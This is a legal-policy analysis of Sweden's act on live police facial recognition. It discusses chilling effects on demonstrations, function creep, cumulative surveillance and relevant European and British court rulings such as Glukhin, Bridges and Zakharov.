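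This comparison is partly right, because a live search does examine everyone who passes. But the motion's description of the bill as mass surveillance of all inhabitants is an exaggeration. A permit covers one person for no more than a month, and the police may not search the crowd for anyone else. The motion cites no research for its claim about abuse. It also warns that companies could watch the whole population, but nothing in the Act permits this.

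Liljeberg's alternative, searching recordings, deserves more attention because under both constitutional and European law, a measure is hard to call necessary if a milder one would do the same job. The police already search recordings to identify victims in large collections of child abuse images, and this method would be enough for much investigative work. But it is too slow when a gunman is about to board a train, and it is not always milder. It therefore supports limiting live searches to cases where hours matter, but is a poor reason to ban them.

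The committee agreed that the technology would limit many people's rights, but thought the threat from organised crime could justify that. It did not discuss whether searching recordings would have been enough.

### Demonstrations and the fear of being watched

People who think they are being watched can change their behaviour even if no one is watching. Lawyers call this a chilling effect when it discourages people from using their rights. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, JO, thought the technology might create a more general feeling of being watched. Some people might stay away from a demonstration for fear that a permit covered them, and JO found that the ministry had not examined this risk thoroughly enough.

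The ministry argued that freedom of assembly would not suffer, because the police would use facial recognition for limited purposes and not for general surveillance. Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter replied that the ministry had misunderstood the problem. People see the camera and know that it can recognise faces, but they cannot see whether the police are using it or who they are looking for, so good rules may do little to reassure them.

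There is some evidence that surveillance affects behaviour. Civil Rights Defenders cite research in which between 34% and 61% of writers and journalists had avoided certain subjects, or considered it, for fear of state surveillance. They also cite a 2024 survey by the human rights institute as evidence that surveillance discourages free expression. But the first study is about what people write, and its figures include those who only considered avoiding a subject. The effect is plausible, but its size is unknown, and neither study shows how many Swedes would stay away from a demonstration because of one police search.

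The Act gives demonstrators some protection. Taking part in a peaceful demonstration is not a ground for a search, and the police may not scan the crowd to find out who attended. But they may scan a demonstration if they have a permit to look for a murder suspect who they believe will be there. If a prosecutor treated a road blockade as sabotage, which is listed in Annex II and carries up to four years in prison, the police could also seek a permit to look for an activist. The proportionality test should normally prevent such a search, but the Act contains no provision to that effect.

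Civil Rights Defenders wanted lawmakers to explain how prosecutors and courts should weigh searches near demonstrations, religious buildings and the premises of associations. The government answered the general demand for guidance by saying that it could not foresee every situation, but searches like these were easy to foresee. Parliament could have required every application to state whether the police expect a demonstration or religious gathering in the area. If they do, the law could have allowed the search only to prevent an immediate danger to life or to find someone suspected of a grave violent crime.

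Justitieutskottet agreed with the government that the law does not go so far as to threaten the free formation of opinion. That is probably right under constitutional law, since the permitted purposes are unrelated to people's views. But the committee did not separately answer JO's point about fear. JO repeated the warning in a later opinion on the proposal about searching recordings, and asked for a clearer explanation of how the test of absolute necessity relates to proportionality.

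### How use could widen

Critics also feared that the police would gradually use the technology for more purposes, a process Swedish lawyers call *ändamålsglidning*. Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter warned that new needs tend to appear once cameras are in place. Justitiekanslern's *Promemorian Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025) gave the risk of future uses as one reason for a much more restrictive approach.

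Arguments of this kind are often speculative, but the Act's history gives them some support. The first inquiry ruled out preventive searches, and less than a year later the ministry proposed them. Swedish Customs asked for the same power before parliament had voted on giving it to the police. The companion proposal on recordings covers Customs and would let investigators run searches for suspects without limiting them to a list of serious crimes. There may be good reasons for each extension, but together they show how quickly the limits can be loosened.

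Live searches are more likely to grow in number than to spread to petty crime. Sweden already uses all three aims that the EU's AI Act permits for them, so a future government would have to persuade the EU to change the law before it could add shoplifting. There is no similar limit on the number of permits, cameras or photographs, and the EU ban does not apply to national security.

Civil Rights Defenders expected criminals to adapt by moving into stairwells, cellars and courtyards, which would lead to demands for even more intrusive systems. This is a reasonable worry about drug dealing, because sellers can choose a corner without a camera. It matters less for a fugitive, who usually has to travel and cannot avoid every station. If the police later ask for cameras in stairwells, their existing use of facial recognition should count against the request.

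### Many surveillance laws at once

The Chancellor of Justice, Thomas Bull, objected that Sweden has been preparing several surveillance laws in parallel, which makes it very difficult to judge whether any one of them is proportionate. Even if every limit in the Act works and the Act is acceptable on its own, it may go too far together with the others. For the same reason, the government cannot defend one intrusion by pointing out that it has already accepted a similar one elsewhere.

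If the police believe a 20-year-old man is planning a shooting, they may be able to listen to his calls under the rules on preventive wiretapping, read his car's number plate and get an alert when his face passes a camera. Each method reveals only part of his day, but together they can show most of it. The Chancellor observed that some people could in principle be under surveillance as soon as they left home. Such surveillance may well be justified if the man really is about to kill someone, but if the tip was wrong, the state has followed an innocent person almost everywhere.

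The government often reasoned in the way the Chancellor warned against. It compared facial recognition with DNA genealogy when deciding that prosecutors should grant permits, and with phone-traffic monitoring when deciding to leave out public representatives. Such comparisons help keep the law consistent, but they treat earlier intrusions as a baseline instead of adding them up.

Civil Rights Defenders said the authorities could already use camera surveillance without a permit, preventive wiretapping, and secret data reading, in which the police break into a phone or computer. It added that the Council on Legislation had warned in October 2024, in an opinion on secret data reading, that the rules had become so complicated that they risked undermining legal certainty. The organisation also thought the burden of live searches would fall unevenly. Police are likely to use them most in places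 with a lot of crime, so people in poor neighbourhoods would pass active cameras more often than others, though they also have the most to gain if the police catch a killer.

The government had appointed an inquiry to review the rules on secret and preventive coercive measures as a whole. Civil Rights Defenders welcomed the inquiry, but thought the government should not introduce facial recognition in the meantime. Such a review may also miss the Act, because the government does not consider live facial recognition a coercive measure.

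Justitieutskottet did not answer the objection about combined effects. It considered the total threat from organised crime but not the total surveillance Sweden has introduced to fight it. The follow-up planned for 2029 could correct this if the government asks for it to cover how often the police use several methods against the same person.

Not all official bodies were this critical. Åklagarmyndigheten, the prosecution authority, welcomed an effective tool for very urgent cases. Sveriges advokatsamfund, the Bar Association, did not object in principle to a national law, but insisted that it be necessary and proportionate and have sufficient safeguards. The Chancellor found the ministry's analysis insufficient as a basis for the law, but did not rule out a narrower law with better support.

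### What courts have required

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with police facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided on 4 July 2023. In 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police found pictures of the protest online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later, apparently with the help of live facial recognition. A Russian court fined him for demonstrating without giving notice.

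In Glukhin v. Russia, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Glukhin's right to private life and his freedom of expression. The court required detailed rules on when the police may use facial recognition, strong safeguards against abuse, and the highest level of justification when the search is live. Russian law had almost no such limits, and Glukhin's offence was minor and peaceful. Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter cited the case to show that safeguards become more important as automated processing grows more advanced, especially when the police use it.

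Unlike the Russian rules, Sweden's Act would not allow a search for someone like Glukhin, and it requires a stated person, purpose, period and area. The judgment does not rule out a democracy using live facial recognition against serious crime, but it does mean that the government cannot satisfy Article 8 merely by describing the method as the processing of existing pictures.

In August 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered less extreme facts in *Bridges*. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged two uses of live facial recognition by South Wales Police, one in a shopping street in Cardiff and one outside a defence exhibition where he was protesting. The court found the use unlawful because the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found that the police's data protection assessment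 was inadequate and that they had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by sex or race.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The court considered the effect on him negligible, and held that a very small intrusion does not become more serious because many other people experience it. This helps the Swedish government, since nearly everyone a search affects is a passer-by. But the reasoning is open to question. If scanning one person does a little harm, scanning a million people surely does more harm than scanning ten, and the Swedish rule that a search area must be no larger than absolutely necessary is based on the same assumption. The court's approach is also little help in judging the intrusion on a person whom the police follow through a city for weeks.

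The third case began when officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge in 2024 because the system had mistaken him for someone else. With Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, he argued that the Metropolitan Police still had too much freedom to decide where to use the technology. According to Biometric Update's *UK government defending police use of facial recognition* (2026), the force's lawyer, Anya Proops, compared finding wanted people in a big city to "looking for stray needles in an enormous, exceptionally dense haystack". She said the invasion of privacy was minimal because the system automatically deletes data about people not on the watchlist.

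The Divisional Court, part of the High Court, ruled for the Metropolitan Police in 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons For AI Use By Public Authorities In Divisional Court's Decision* (2026) presents the judgment as a source of lessons for other public bodies that use AI. The outcome suggests that the defects identified in *Bridges* can be fixed without a ban, even in a country with no specific law on the technology. However, British judgments do not bind Swedish courts, and British police are not subject to the AI Act's requirement of a permit for each search.

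Measured against these cases, the Act does well on some points and less well on others:

| What the courts looked for | What the Act offers | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who can be a target | One particular person, for one of five purposes | A wide range of crimes |
| Limits on place | An area no larger than absolutely necessary | A permit can cover the whole country |
| A serious reason | Absolute necessity and a proportionality test | No special rule for demonstrations |
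| Safeguards against abuse | A permit from a prosecutor or court | The police can start alone in an emergency |
| Checks for bias | An assessment before first use | No duty to test the software independently |

Bias could be harder to challenge in Sweden than in Britain, where Bridges could rely on a law that obliges public authorities to consider equality. Civil Rights Defenders pointed out that Sweden's Discrimination Act does not cover police work, and that the government had no timetable for changing this. The group's evidence on errors came from London trials in 2018 and 2019, in which 81% of matches were wrong, but false alerts have since become rare. Even so, anyone the software misidentifies still needs a way to show that the police should have tested it better. Justitieutskottet referred to data protection rules, under which the police must minimise the risk of discrimination and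 mistaken identity.

An Article 8 challenge would have the best chance against a preventive search. Civil Rights Defenders cited *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, a 2015 judgment on phone interception. Under that judgment, people must be able to have secret surveillance reviewed, either because the authorities notify them afterwards or because anyone who suspects surveillance can seek a review without being notified. In Sweden, the target of a preventive search is not notified and cannot appeal, and the Commission on Security and Integrity Protection cannot overturn the permit. The European court might accept this for a single alert at a station, which reveals far less than a recorded phone call, but would find it harder to accept if the police had followed an innocent person for a month.
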